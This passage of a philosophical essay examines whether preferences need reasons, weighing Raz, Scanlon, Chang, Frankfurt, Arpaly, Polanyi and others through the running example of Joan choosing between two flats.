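Smithies and Weiss accept the point about double counting for desires that rest on beliefs. If someone wants to avoid a man because she has good grounds for thinking him dangerous, her desire adds nothing to those grounds. If her belief is paranoid, the desire gives her no reason to avoid him. But they think that people also want some things for no further reason, and that treating these desires as reasons doesn't count any reason twice. Chang replies similarly, citing her occasional desire to turn a cartwheel on the pavement. So the argument depends on Raz's claim that every desire except a mere urge involves a belief in reasons.

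Broome (2005) supports Raz with a different argument in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*. He finds it incredible that people could give themselves a reason to pursue an end just by adopting it, since the end might be pointless, stupid or harmful. Derek Parfit also denied that desires give reasons, and he argued that some preferences are irrational because of what they are preferences for.

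### Desire as attention to apparent reasons

Raz's first step seems too strong, since someone can want a cigarette while believing she has no good reason to smoke. T. M. Scanlon's account of desire in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) allows for this, because the considerations that keep drawing a person's attention only have to seem to count in favour of what she wants. For example, a man may find himself eagerly reading advertisements for computers, and the features of the new models may strike him as reasons to buy one, although he believes his old computer is perfectly adequate.

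Scanlon applied this view even to thirst, which seems to move people without any thought of reasons. He claimed that a thirsty person is moved to drink because she takes something, such as the pleasure of relieving her thirst, to be a reason for drinking. He used Quinn's radio man, who sees nothing good about radios being on, to show what a bare urge lacks.

Scanlon's account of desire explains why he thought that desires almost never give reasons. What seems to the man to be a reason for buying a computer either is one or isn't. If a new computer would help him write his papers faster, that is his reason to buy it. If it would do nothing for him, his only possible reason is that buying it would end the nagging desire.

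Scanlon did give desires a smaller role. There are many worthwhile ways to spend a life, and a person has good reason to choose only among those that appeal to her. She may therefore have a reason to become a philosopher only if philosophy attracts her, but the reason itself is that philosophy is worthwhile. This could explain why Joan should take the Mill Street flat when both flats are good. Its merits would give her a reason because it appeals to her. In practice, this comes close to saying that her preference gives her a reason, since the same merits would not have given her that reason if the flat had not appealed to her.

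Copp and Sobel think that Scanlon's account of desire attributes desires to people who lack them and misses desires that people have. A man might be unable to stop thinking about the features of new computers, see them as reasons to buy one, and still have no desire for one. He might only wish the thoughts would stop. A person can also calmly want to go home at the end of the day without any insistent thoughts of home. Babies and cats want things too, and they have no idea of a reason. Scanlon could say that babies have only urges, but it is more natural to say that a baby wants its mother.

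One can connect wanting to goodness without attributing thoughts about reasons to babies. *Lacking, Needing, and Wanting* defends the view that to want something is to lack something one needs, where what a thing needs depends on what it is to be a good thing of its kind. A baby can need comfort without thinking that comfort is good. But the view fits Joan's case less well, because she needs a flat but doesn't seem to need the one in Mill Street.

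### Where the chain of reasons ends

On the value-based view, the regress of reasons ends in something good rather than in a want. When Joan's friend asks why she wants to finish translating her novel, Joan can say that it is a wonderful book and that people who read only English can't read it yet. This is a fact about the book and its readers, so it doesn't need a further want to support it.

Scanlon's account gives the same result. Suppose the apparent reason for wanting a thing is that it would satisfy another desire. That desire also consists partly in something's seeming to be a reason, so the person must eventually reach a consideration that is not a desire. Joan's final preferences would then have reasons even though they don't serve any further aim.

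The Humean reply is that such facts matter to Joan only because she already cares about them. This reply is strongest when the chain of reasons ends in enjoyment. Scanlon said that Joan has a reason to eat ice cream because she would enjoy it, not because she wants it. Copp and Sobel ask what enjoyment is, if it involves no desire. If it is only a kind of tingle, it is unclear why anyone has more reason to seek it than pins and needles. If it is a tingle that Joan likes, her liking it seems to be what gives her the reason, and liking is the sort of attitude that Humeans call a desire.

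This objection seems right about ice cream. It is less convincing about the novel, because Joan may think the translation would be worth having even if she were bored with it. But then she needs to say what makes this true. Scanlon declined to explain reasons in other terms, so when asked what makes it true that there is a reason to do something, he could say only that there is one. Both sides therefore leave something unexplained, which is a want for Hume and a truth about reasons for Scanlon. Smithies and Weiss end their explanation with a feeling of attraction, which they compare to a perception because it supports other attitudes without needing support itself.

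The advantage of the value-based view is that it allows Joan to be wrong about her final preferences. If the novel is dull and derivative, on this view she has less reason to finish it than she thinks. A Humean can say that she has a false belief about the novel, but not that she is wrong to value what she values in it.

### Wanting what one sees no good in

If people can want things in which they see nothing good, then wanting does not have to be a response to apparent reasons. Michael Stocker argued for this in *Desiring the Bad* (1979). He thought that people can want something because it is bad. For example, someone in a rage may want to say something cruel to a friend just because it will hurt. Stocker also argued that people are not always moved by what they value. A person in despair may see as clearly as ever what good she could do, and no longer want to do it. This case is less relevant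 because it shows only that people don't always want what they see as good, not that they can want what they see no good in.

Defenders of the guise of the good have several answers. Tenenbaum's *Guise of the Good* explains that "good" here need not mean morally good, so a person with no interest in morality is not a counterexample. The angry friend may see some good in getting even, or in showing that she won't tolerate mistreatment. In *The Guise of the Bad*, Raz distinguishes doing something for the reason that it is bad from being moved by the features that make it bad. He argues that such cases only appear to conflict with the guise of the good.

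These answers may make the view too easy to defend. If revenge, defiance and relief all count as goods, it is hard to imagine a want that would refute the view, and the claim that people see some good in whatever they want has little content. Anscombe's test was stricter, because it at least ruled out the desire for a saucer of mud.

Kieran Setiya argued that seeing an action as good is not enough to make it intelligible. Suppose a man is counting blades of grass and, when asked why, says only that he thinks it is a good thing to do. His answer makes the counting no easier to understand. Boswell replies that this objection has force only because defenders of the guise of the good have said so little about what makes an action intelligible. Anscombe had part of an answer, since she required the person to say what was good about the thing. If the man says counting soothes him, his behaviour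 makes sense. But a Humean can explain this equally well by saying that he wants to feel calm. Understanding someone's want therefore doesn't show that it is a response to something good.

Whims are a more difficult case for the view. Copp and Sobel describe a woman who takes a short cut through a rose garden and stops to smell a rose. She says she had no particular reason and just felt like it. Scanlon called such cases special and rather trivial, and conceded that an urge like hers might give her a minor reason. If so, people sometimes act without an apparent reason, and wants sometimes give reasons. *Reasons, Desire and Intentional Actions* likewise notes that people plausibly do some things intentionally but for no reason. Perhaps the woman expected the rose to smell nice and took this to be a reason, but she may not have thought about it at all.

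Raz's *Intention and value* (2017) takes the more cautious position that believing an action has value is not an essential part of intending it, although human beings who act with an intention do in fact believe that the action has some value. On this view, the guise of the good is a claim about how people act, and the woman in the rose garden may still be an exception. But if she did act for no reason, her case does not show that her whim gave her a reason. A defender of the value-based view can accept that people sometimes want things for no reason and still deny that these wants justify anything.

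### Reasons to prefer one good thing to another

Most of these arguments concern wanting a thing, not preferring it to something else. A reason to prefer Mill Street must favour it over Elm Street, and such reasons plainly exist. In *Reasons as Reasons for Preferences*, Rowland (2022) gives the example of Melbourne's better food and music, which are a reason to go there rather than to Canberra, and also a reason to prefer going there. Rowland argues that all reasons for actions, beliefs and other attitudes are really reasons for preferences. On this view, to have a reason to go to Melbourne is to have a reason to prefer going over not going, perhaps provided that one can go for that reason.

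Rowland's evidence is that reasons for preferences and other reasons nearly always occur together, while reasons for preferences also occur alone. If a demon will punish everyone who doesn't turn into a killer whale for a minute, people have a reason to prefer turning into one, but no reason to do it, because they can't. So reasons for preferences can't just be reasons for actions. If Rowland is right, anyone who denies that there are reasons for preferences must deny that there are reasons for anything else. That would mean it makes sense to ask for a reason for a preference, but not that every preference needs one.

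Sometimes, though, no such reason exists, and Raz thought this was normal. *Beyond Rationalism* reports his view that when people face a choice, reasons usually support several options, and none more than the others. This can happen even when the options aren't equally good, because they may be good in ways that no one can rank, as when one flat is quieter and the other sunnier. Raz concluded that reasons alone cannot fully explain what people want. Joan may therefore be able to give her friend a good reason for liking the Mill Street flat but none for preferring it to the one in Elm Street. On Raz's view, she could choose it without making any mistake.

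## The view that wanting, loving or committing can itself give a reason

Chang thinks that when the merits of the two flats favour neither, Joan's wanting the one in Mill Street can give her a reason to take it. On Chang's hybrid view, some reasons come from what a person wants and others from what is good about the thing wanted. She assumes without argument that not all reasons come from desires, and argues against philosophers such as Raz, Scanlon and Parfit, who think that none, or almost none, do.

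### Feeling like it

Chang argues, against Raz and Scanlon, that a person can feel attracted to something without any thought of reasons. For example, a slice of chocolate cake may appeal to a diabetic who knows that he dislikes it and that one bite would kill him. A young child can want mashed carrots without having the concept of a reason. Wanting ice cream also need not involve an inclination to judge anything, unlike looking at a stick in water, which leaves a person still inclined to judge that the stick is bent. Chang grants that many people then look for reasons for whatever attracts them, but she calls them "rationalizers" and thinks this habit is not part of wanting.

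She also distinguishes felt attraction from urges. On her account, thirst is a feeling that isn't about anything, so it makes no sense to ask what reasons someone has for being thirsty. Her desire to turn a cartwheel is about something, and it makes sense to ask for her reasons even if she has none. Thirst is a doubtful example, since a thirsty person wants a drink. But Chang can still use the distinction to agree that Quinn's radio man has no reason to turn on radios, because he has only an urge.

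Chang points out that her opponents admit exceptions. Raz conceded that if a pear and a banana are both acceptable, it would be irrational to want the banana and take the pear. Scanlon made an exception for whims, such as feeling like taking one route home. Parfit disliked the touch of velvet but didn't think people who like it are making a mistake. Chang argues that someone who likes the feel of velvet has a reason to go on touching it. When she put this to Parfit, he agreed that he might have to qualify his claim that no desires give reasons. But he said that such likings are special because they can only concern present sensations. She finds it hard to see why this should matter, since a person who likes how velvet feels may also want the feeling to continue, and the same attraction is present in both attitudes.

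Her main example is Buridan's ass, which stands midway between two identical bales of hay. If it feels like eating the left one, Chang thinks that it has most reason to go left and that going right would be puzzling. The greater pleasure of eating the left bale doesn't seem to be a separate reason, because the bales are identical and any extra pleasure would consist in the ass's feeling like eating that one. The ass also seems to act for a reason, unlike people who absent-mindedly drum their fingers, because its attention is fixed on the bale. And it need not be trying to get rid of a nagging desire, since it might be quite content with the other bale.

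The ass wants the left bale without being attracted to any of its features, just as Joan might want the Mill Street flat itself and not its quiet or its stairwell. Chang argues that if this kind of attraction can give a reason, so can attraction to a feature, because a feature such as quiet is just another object a person can be drawn to. On her view, even a brute preference can justify action, provided the person feels it as an attraction.

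However, the puzzle about going right might have another explanation. An action can be odd because it doesn't fit the agent's attitudes, even if those attitudes give no reason for anything. Archer would add that a coin toss could have settled the choice just as well. Chang answers that attractions also count when the other reasons are unequal. If she feels like Chinese food, that is a reason to have it even if an Italian meal would be better in every other respect. She might have more reason on the merits to become a doctor, and still have most reason overall to become a philosopher because philosophy attracts her. A coin toss couldn't outweigh her reasons to become a doctor. But, as with the extra rent for the Mill Street flat, the reason may be the expected enjoyment and not the attraction. The case of the identical bales avoids this difficulty, but it can't show that an attraction outweighs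 other reasons, because the other reasons are equal.

Chang also tries to reconcile her view with the idea that reasons come from facts about the action and its object. She is terrified of cockroaches, which she takes to be harmless, so nothing about a cockroach gives her a reason to run away. But running away would also calm her fear, and under that description she has a reason to do it. In the same way, signing the Mill Street lease would be both renting a flat and doing what Joan feels like doing. A supporter of the value-based view might say that Chang has a reason to run because fear is unpleasant and relief from it is good. That explanation is less plausible for a mild attraction that Joan could ignore without discomfort.

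### Two careers and a small raise

Reasons may favour neither of two options because the options are equally good. But a well-known argument tries to show that many choices are not like this. Suppose Joan is choosing between careers as a translator and as a lawyer.

1. As a career for Joan, translating is neither better nor worse than law.
2. Translating with an extra £500 a year is better than translating without it.
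3. Translating with the extra £500 is not better than law.
4. If translating and law were equally good, anything better than translating would also be better than law. By steps 2 and 3, the better-paid translating career is better than translating but not better than law. So the two careers are not equally good.
5. So translating is not better than law, worse than it or equally good.

In *Hard Choices*, Chang calls this the small-improvement argument and illustrates it with lemon sorbet and apple pie, to which she adds whipped cream. The statistician Leonard Savage used a similar test in 1954 to distinguish preference from indifference, since someone who is indifferent between two things should prefer either of them once it gets slightly better. Chang stresses that every step must compare the options in the same respect. If the extra money did not affect how good a career is for Joan, step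 2 would be false.

One objection is that translating might be better or worse than law, and Joan can't tell. Chang replies that ignorance can't explain the dessert case, because Joan is the authority on which dessert tastes better to her now. Chang thinks a person can also be sure enough for practical purposes that neither career is better, just as someone can be sure enough that she turned off the kitchen lights not to go back and check. But she adds that being sure enough takes more when the stakes are higher. Joan has tried neither career, so she may well not know something that would decide between them.

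It may instead be vague which career is better, just as it may be vague whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Chang accepts that the small-improvement argument alone doesn't rule this out. She separately objects that if the matter were only vague, Joan could reasonably settle it any way she liked, and the choice would not be hard in the way it seems to be.

Even if the argument succeeds, we still need to know how the careers are related. Raz took such cases to show that the options are incomparable. Incomparability is stronger than incommensurability, which means only that no common unit measures the options' value. For example, there may be no unit for measuring both a slice of apple pie and a lifetime's achievement, but the achievement plainly contributes more to a person's well-being.

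Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, proposes that two options can be comparable, or "on a par", even when neither is better and they are not equal. Her argument starts with a wretched career translating instruction manuals for almost no pay. This career is clearly worse than law, so the two are comparable. She then improves it in small steps until it becomes the career that Joan is considering. Chang argues that no such step could make comparable careers incomparable, so Joan's option is comparable with law too.

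In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) objects that this argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable". Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but it doesn't follow that a single grain is a heap. Chang has defended the argument against the worry about vagueness, but Elson argues that her defence covers only one of the two ways vagueness could undermine it.

Whether the two careers are on a par or incomparable, they are not exactly equal for Joan. If they were, an extra £500 would settle the matter, and it doesn't. She can therefore lack a reason to prefer either career even though they differ greatly. People would then often have no reason for their preference in some of their most important choices, such as where to live and whether to have children.

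### Picking and choosing

Joan may not need a preference to act. In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser describe picking as selecting one option without preferring it to the others. A shopper who takes one of several identical cans of soup is picking. She has a reason to take a can but no reason to take that one rather than another, and this is not irrational. If Joan took the Mill Street flat in this way, her friend would be wrong to ask why she prefers it, since she has no such preference.

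Chang agrees that people sometimes pick. But she thinks that a shopper who feels drawn to one can of soup has a reason to take it, and that some choices are too important for picking. In *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, she imagines someone deciding whether to become a philosopher or a trapeze artist. The person has studied both careers, asked people she trusts, and become practically certain that her reasons favour neither. It would still seem a mistake to pick a career as if it were a can of soup. She would more naturally keep deliberating, but it is unclear what is left to deliberate about.

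Chang answers that the person is deciding what to make a reason for herself. She might take the thrill of performing as a reason to join the circus, and from then on have most reason to join it. This partly determines what Chang calls her rational identity, roughly the person she would be if she always did what she had most reason to do. Most people's rational identity doesn't depend on what they eat for dinner, so they can just pick a dish, though a great chef might have to choose.

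There are other possible explanations of why people agonise over careers. If practical certainty is harder to reach when more is at stake, someone who goes on deliberating may suspect that she has missed something. She may also be trying to find out which career attracts her. To show that the person is creating a reason, Chang needs a case in which more information and self-knowledge wouldn't help.

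### Making a reason by committing oneself

Chang (2013), in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, uses love to illustrate how a commitment can itself give a reason. Suppose a woman has been seeing a man on and off for years, and he is now in hospital. Before she commits herself to him, emptying his bedpan is up to the nurses. Afterwards, it seems to her that she has a reason to empty it, and if he needs a kidney, she may have a reason to donate one of hers.

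This commitment isn't a promise, because he would have to be aware of a promise, and she could resolve that he is the one for her without his knowing. Chang argues that it can't be a belief that he is specially valuable either, because everyone could see the evidence for that, and not everyone is committed to him. It also isn't an intention to help him, since Chang denies that people can get a reason to do something just by intending to do it.

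Chang concludes that a commitment is an act of will by which a person makes something a reason. She compares it to giving a word a meaning. She can decide that "glig" will mean a philosophy paper that is clear, interesting and insightful, and for her it then does. Similarly, the woman can make the man's need for a kidney a reason for her to give him one.

Chang holds that a commitment can never overturn "given" reasons, meaning reasons that do not come from an act of will. Suppose the woman is a cancer researcher close to developing a vaccine, and the anaesthetic would damage her creativity. She then has more reason to keep her kidney, though it is indeterminate how much more. Committing herself to the man would narrow the gap but not reverse it. Committing is therefore weaker than wanting in one respect, because Chang thinks a felt desire can sometimes outweigh an option's merits.

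The comparison with words is of limited help. Words have the meanings that people give them, so it isn't surprising that someone can introduce a new one, but it is disputed whether people can introduce reasons in a similar way. Chang, in *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, admits that such a power seems mysterious. She suggests elsewhere that a limited power is easier to believe in than an unlimited one, just as someone with no talent may be able to colour in a master's drawing but not to paint the scene unaided.

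The woman's reasons can also be explained more simply by her relationship with the man. They have spent years together, and he has probably come to rely on her. Chang accepts that his expectations would give her additional reasons, and perhaps a duty. To separate these from the commitment, we can consider someone who commits herself to a stranger, as Chang says a person could do with Brad Pitt while alone in her living room. Few people would think this gives her any special reason to donate a kidney to him. Chang could answer that her reasons to keep the kidney already decide the matter. But if such reasons would be less decisive for the woman with the boyfriend, that seems to be because of the relationship, which existed before she committed herself.

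### Love

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made a similar claim about love, which he didn't regard as a choice. In *The Reasons of Love* (2004), he argued that people need not love things because they see value in them, and that things often become valuable to a person because she loves them. His love for his children, for example, gave them the particular value they had for him, and it wasn't based on an assessment of their worth. Frankfurt thought that love consists mainly in caring about the good of the beloved for its own sake, and that it gives the lover reasons she would otherwise lack. On his view, a mother's love for her son is a fact about her will that she doesn't control, so she can't stop loving him by deciding to.

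An example from Bernard Williams may seem to support Frankfurt. In *Persons, Character and Morality*, Williams discusses a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If the man thinks that she is his wife and that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations, Williams says that he has "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped that the first thought would be enough.

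However, this doesn't show that love creates reasons, or that it needs none. If someone asks why he saved her, "She's my wife" is a perfectly good answer, and it refers to something other than his desire to save her. Williams was objecting to the idea that the man must also justify himself by a general moral principle, and the man can be right not to look for that further justification while still having a reason.

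Niko Kolodny, in *Love as Valuing a Relationship* (2003), argues that people love others because of their relationships with them, so "she's my wife" states the kind of reason that love responds to. This explains why Joan wouldn't exchange her brother for a funnier man. If she loved her brother for his jokes, she would have more reason to love the funnier man, but that man isn't her brother. It also explains why it seems wrong for a father to feel nothing for his daughter, though not for a stranger's daughter. If love only created reasons, the father would have had no reason to love her in the first place. Frankfurt could reply that the father has duties to his daughter whether or not he loves her, but a father who fulfilled them all without love would still seem to be missing something.

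Kolodny's view has more difficulty with the beginning of a romance, when there is hardly a relationship to value. David Velleman's *Love as a Moral Emotion* (1999) avoids this problem by holding that love responds to a value that every person has. Since everyone has this value, it can't be a reason to love one person more than another. Velleman thinks that we come to love the people whose looks and behavior let us see their value. If so, love resembles choice as Raz describes it, since a woman may have a good reason to love her husband without having a reason to love him rather than someone else.

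Samuel Scheffler combines the two ideas. As Chang reports, he holds that relationships give people reasons because they are valuable, and that part of their value lies in the participants' valuing them. A friendship would be worth little if neither person cared about the other. This seems a better account of most love than Frankfurt's, because it lets love add to a person's reasons without creating them all. It is harder to apply to Joan's preference for a flat she has seen once, because she has no shared history with it to value.

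### Whether wanting could make anything worth doing

All these views face an objection that philosophers call bootstrapping, after the idea of lifting oneself by one's own bootstraps. If wanting, loving or committing creates reasons, a person could seemingly make anything worth doing. G. A. Cohen raised this problem against Christine Korsgaard, who follows Kant in tracing all practical reasons to the will. Cohen pointed out that a Mafioso could then give himself a reason to maim his rival by willing it.

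Chang first replied that people can create reasons only when their given reasons don't settle what to do. The Mafioso's given reasons rule out attacking his rival, so he can't create a reason to do it. In her later paper, Chang allows that he might create a reason, but not one that could justify the attack. The earlier reply is more plausible in the Mafioso's case. But if it were right, the cancer researcher's commitment wouldn't count, because her given reasons already favour keeping her kidney. To allow that her commitment makes a difference, Chang has to allow that the Mafioso's might too.

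Chang's view of felt desires allows a different reply, since on that view they give reasons only where what a person feels like is relevant. It is relevant to choosing dinner, but not to deciding whether to rescue one drowning stranger or two. So a man who felt like maiming his rival would presumably have no reason to do it. This avoids the repugnant conclusion that Kriegel had to explain away in the case of Kambanda, but it means that facts about the situation, rather than the person's desires, determine when desires give reasons.

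Frankfurt discussed a man who cares intensely about not stepping on the cracks in the pavement. By caring about this, the man makes it important to him, but Frankfurt thought the man was mistaken, because avoiding the cracks isn't worth caring about. This verdict is sensible, but it seems to imply that what is worth caring about doesn't depend entirely on what people care about, unless it means only that the man's concern gets in the way of other things he cares about.

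These limits prevent the worst results, but the objection also applies to harmless choices. Chang imagines a world where the only reasons concern how to tie one's shoelaces. If someone has no more reason to use a single loop than a double one, she can make the efficiency of the single loop her reason. Chang sees nothing wrong with this, because neither way of tying them is bad. A critic could agree that it does no harm but still doubt that the person has created a reason, since she seems only to have made an arbitrary choice and decided to stick to it.

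The doubt is greater when the same consideration counts twice. The thrill of performing was already a reason to join the circus, and it wasn't enough to settle the matter. Chang thinks that the would-be trapeze artist can will it to be a second reason, just as an apple can exert both a gravitational and an electromagnetic force. But this comparison assumes that the will is a separate source of reasons. The trapeze artist could also make her cousin's whim a reason to join the circus, although it was irrelevant before. If someone asks why she willed that and not something in favour of philosophy, Chang says the question is misguided, since reasons don't guide stipulating. Her choice of career would then rest on a reason that she had no reason to choose.

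Chang also says that people can create reasons only for themselves. If Joan could create reasons for others, her brother could cancel them by willing the opposite, and the same thing would both be and not be a reason for him. So even if Joan's commitment to living in Mill Street gives her a reason to live there, it doesn't give her brother a reason to live there with her.

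## The view that good reasons may be impossible to state

Anscombe expected people to be able to describe the good they see in what they want. Other philosophers agree that people need reasons for what they want but deny that they must be able to state them. In *Beyond Words*, Ebels-Duggan (2017) compares two students who both rightly think that Shakespeare is a great writer. One has memorised a list of great writers, while the other has read the plays and come to love them. Ebels-Duggan thinks the second student has the better reasons, although he may be unable to say what makes the plays great. She argues that even an expert teacher couldn't state his reasons in full, because if he could, the first student could come to appreciate the plays just from the teacher's description.

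Ebels-Duggan says the same about love. People don't come to love someone by following an argument, and we would worry about anyone who got married because of one. She objects to Frankfurt's view that love needs no reasons, because it makes asking why you love someone like asking why you have a headache. Unlike a headache, love includes a conviction that the other person is valuable. She suggests, more tentatively, that even a love of coffee ice cream may be partly a response to reasons.

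Her argument about the teacher may prove less than she thinks. Perhaps the teacher can list everything that makes the plays great, and the first student still doesn't appreciate it, just as someone can know that a joke depends on a pun without finding it funny. Reading the plays would then help him appreciate reasons that someone else could state. But Joan can still have a reason that she can't state, even if a more articulate person could state it for her.

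### Tacit knowledge

The best-known account of how this is possible comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) pointed out that people can ride a bicycle without knowing how they keep their balance, or while being wrong about how they do it. They can also recognise an acquaintance at a glance, although any description they gave would fit millions of other people. British police at the time helped witnesses build a likeness from a file of 550 facial characteristics, but the picture was still only one clue among others.

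Polanyi explained this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. A person has focal awareness of what she is attending to, and subsidiary awareness of what she relies on to attend to it. When Joan recognises her brother, she attends to him and relies on the set of his eyes and mouth. If she switched her attention to those details, she might no longer recognise the face. Similarly, a batsman who looks at his bat instead of the ball will miss the ball. In the stairwell at Mill Street, Joan may have relied on the doormats and the state of the noticeboard while attending only to what sort of building it was. That would help explain why she has nothing to tell her friend about those details.

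Some experiments support the idea that people can learn from things they can't identify. In one that Polanyi describes, psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The participants began to expect a shock when they saw those syllables, but named the wrong ones when questioned. In another, psychologists showed people a smiling face too briefly for them to identify it, and they then saw unsmiling faces as smiling slightly. The first participants had learned something true, because the syllables did predict shocks. The hidden smile misled people, so it influenced them without giving them a reason, like the smell of floor polish.

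Tacit knowledge also isn't a preference. Joan may know that the neighbours in Mill Street will leave her in peace, but this explains her preference only if she wants to be left in peace. Polanyi's account therefore works best for things that people want as a means to something else, or as an instance of it. It doesn't show that there are tacit reasons for wanting things for their own sake.

### Huckleberry Finn

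The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that people can respond to a reason even while they sincerely deny that it is one. Her main example is Huckleberry Finn's failure to turn in Jim, an escaped slave. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is a white boy rafting down the Mississippi with Jim. He sets off in a canoe to report Jim and meets two armed slave hunters, who ask whether the man on his raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell the truth but can't, and says the man is white. Afterwards he feels he has done wrong through weakness.

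Jonathan Bennett, who introduced the example to philosophers, thought that Huck's sympathy had defeated his bad moral principles. Arpaly, in *Moral Worth*, gives Huck more credit because she thinks he acts for the right reason. In their time together, she thinks, Huck has come to see Jim as a person, though he has never put this into words, even to himself, and this is why he can't betray Jim. In another of her examples, a Jewish extremist called Ron wants to kill Tamara but refrains because she is Jewish. Ron does the right thing but deserves no praise for it, because he isn't moved by the fact that Tamara is a person.

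Arpaly makes a similar claim about rationality. The blog post *acting rationally* (2019) discusses her case of Emily, a chemistry doctoral student who judges that she should continue but feels dissatisfied and unmotivated. If these feelings are a response to signs that chemistry doesn't suit her, leaving may be more rational than staying. On the view that rationality is coherence, Emily would be at fault for leaving against her own judgement. Arpaly can accept that there is some fault. *Rational Akrasia* (2009) quotes a passage from her book *Unprincipled Virtue*, where she says that a person may be only trivially irrational in going against her judgement when following it would be significantly irrational. She isn't advising people to ignore their best judgement, and it is hard to see how they could follow such advice, because if Emily became convinced that she should trust her feelings,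 leaving would be her best judgement.

It is hard to know what moves someone like Huck, though. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, argues that Huck may have sensed only that Jim deserved somewhat better treatment than slaves usually received. This would explain the lie to the slave hunters equally well, and also why Huck later helps his friend Tom Sawyer keep Jim locked up as part of a game. The boys badly damage Jim's teeth by hiding a piece of brass candlestick in his food, and they fill his cabin with rats, snakes and spiders. Huck never questions slavery, and finally decides that Jim is "white inside". Clarke accepts that people can act well against their own judgement, but thinks Arpaly is too confident about which unconscious perceptions are responsible. Likewise, if Joan's friend tells her "You must have sensed something about the place", the friend is only guessing.

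Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, doubts that Huck is unaware of his moral reason. Twain described the episode as a collision between "a sound heart" and "a deformed conscience", and Holton thinks Huck can already recognise the feeling in his heart as a moral one. Arpaly has replied that her argument doesn't depend on what Twain meant. That is fair if she only wants to show that such a case is possible, but Holton thinks it is significant that philosophers have struggled to find realistic ones.

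Holton also quotes a childhood memory of Twain's that seems to me a better example for this position. When he was ten, Twain saw a man throw a lump of iron ore at a slave for doing something awkwardly, and the slave died within the hour. The boy believed that the man had a right to kill his slave, but the act seemed "somehow wrong, though why wrong I was not deep enough to explain". He was aware of his reaction and had an excellent reason for it, but he couldn't have said what the reason was.

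### Feelings as a way of learning

Peter Railton's *The affective dog and its rational tale* (2014) offers an explanation of how a feeling could come to track reasons in this way. Some psychologists treat intuitions as automatic responses of the affective system, the part of the mind that produces feelings. But Railton draws on research suggesting that this system is flexible and learns from experience.

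A simple model from psychology shows how such learning could work. Suppose that a person's feeling about a kind of thing reflects an estimate of how well it will turn out. After each experience, the estimate moves part of the way towards the actual result:

new estimate = old estimate + *a* × (result − old estimate)

Here *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how quickly she learns. If *a* is ¼ and Joan expects an old building with stone stairs to be 5 out of 10, living in one that turns out to be 9 raises her estimate to 6. After several more good experiences, she will feel drawn to buildings like that. But the model keeps only the latest estimate, not the results that produced it. So Joan's feeling could rest on years of evidence that she can't recall.

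This makes it plausible that feelings can carry information, but whether they track what is good depends on what counts as a good result. If 9 means only that Joan liked living there, Hume's followers can accept the whole account, because her feelings would predict what she will like, and her likings would need no reasons. A defender of the value-based view would have to show that her likings are responses to something good.

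Learning also depends on the experiences a person happens to have. Someone who grows up among slave owners may learn to feel uneasy about helping a slave escape. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* accepts that moral intuitions come from sophisticated learning, but argues that philosophers need to give reasons to trust their intuitions before relying on them in arguments.

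### Inherited habits and local knowledge

In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), Edmund Burke defended what he called prejudices, meaning settled, inherited opinions. He thought that each person has only a small stock of reason and does better to draw on what nations have accumulated over many generations. A custom may have lasted because it solves a problem that everyone has forgotten. If people abandon it because nobody can justify it, the problem may return.

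However, the reason for a custom need not be a person's reason for following it. Suppose Joan's family has always avoided ground-floor flats because several of their ancestors lived near a river that flooded. If Joan dislikes ground-floor flats only because her parents did, she isn't responding to the danger of floods. There may be a good reason for her to have this preference, but it is not her tacit reason. And if she is looking at flats on top of a hill, there may no longer be any reason for the preference.

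The political scientist James C. Scott gives a more recent version of the argument in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). He describes how German foresters from the eighteenth century onwards replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, so that officials could measure the timber and predict the yield. The first crop did well, but later ones did much worse, because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and dead wood that kept the soil fertile. Scott calls such a forest "legible" to the state. He thinks administrators who insist on legibility often destroy practical knowledge that doesn't fit into their tables. He uses the Greek word *metis* for this knowledge.

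Much of this knowledge can be put into words, so it is not strictly tacit. One of Scott's examples is the advice to plant maize when the oak leaves are as big as a squirrel's ear. Any farmer could say this to another, though it would be little use to an official who wanted a single planting date for the whole country. A preference can therefore be illegible to one listener and clear to another. Joan's friend may not understand her, but someone who had rented as many flats as she has might understand at once.

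### Prejudice and manipulation

The trouble with this defence of unexplained preferences is that anyone can use it. Suppose the owner of the Mill Street flat turns away applicants with foreign surnames. He says he can't explain why, but that after thirty years he has a sense of who will cause trouble. He could claim tacit knowledge or feelings shaped by experience, and if his neighbours also turn these applicants away, he could appeal to custom. Huck's conscience, which made him feel he should hand Jim over, was also an inherited habit.

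The defence is just as useful to people who have been misled. If an estate agent baked bread in the flat before Joan's visit, her attraction to the flat would feel the same to her as one based on good evidence. In experiments on "anchoring", researchers ask people whether the average German car costs more or less than some figure, then ask them to estimate the average. People who hear $100,000 can be expected to give estimates about $35,000 higher than those who hear $30,000. They confidently deny that the figure affected them.

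These cases don't refute the view that people can have reasons they can't state. But a person could say "I may have a reason I can't put into words" just as well about any preference, so it can't support one preference over another. Joan needs some way to find out whether she has such a reason.

### Testing for a tacit reason

Changing one feature at a time can reveal what a person is responding to. If the landlord receives two applications that differ only in surname and prefers the one with the English name, the surname is making the difference, whatever he believes about his instincts. Joan could go back to Mill Street on a day when nobody has polished the floors. If the flat no longer attracts her, the smell of polish was probably responsible. She might still decide that she would enjoy living with the smell, which would be a small reason to take the flat. Asking her to list her reasons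 would be less reliable, since some experiments suggest that giving reasons can change what people prefer.

Joan can also look at how similar preferences turned out. If she has felt this way about six buildings and the neighbours were quiet in five of them, that is some evidence that she can recognise quiet buildings. But she needs to compare this with the buildings that didn't attract her, where the neighbours may have been just as quiet. Similarly, the landlord's record is weaker evidence than it seems, because he never finds out how the people he turned away would have behaved.

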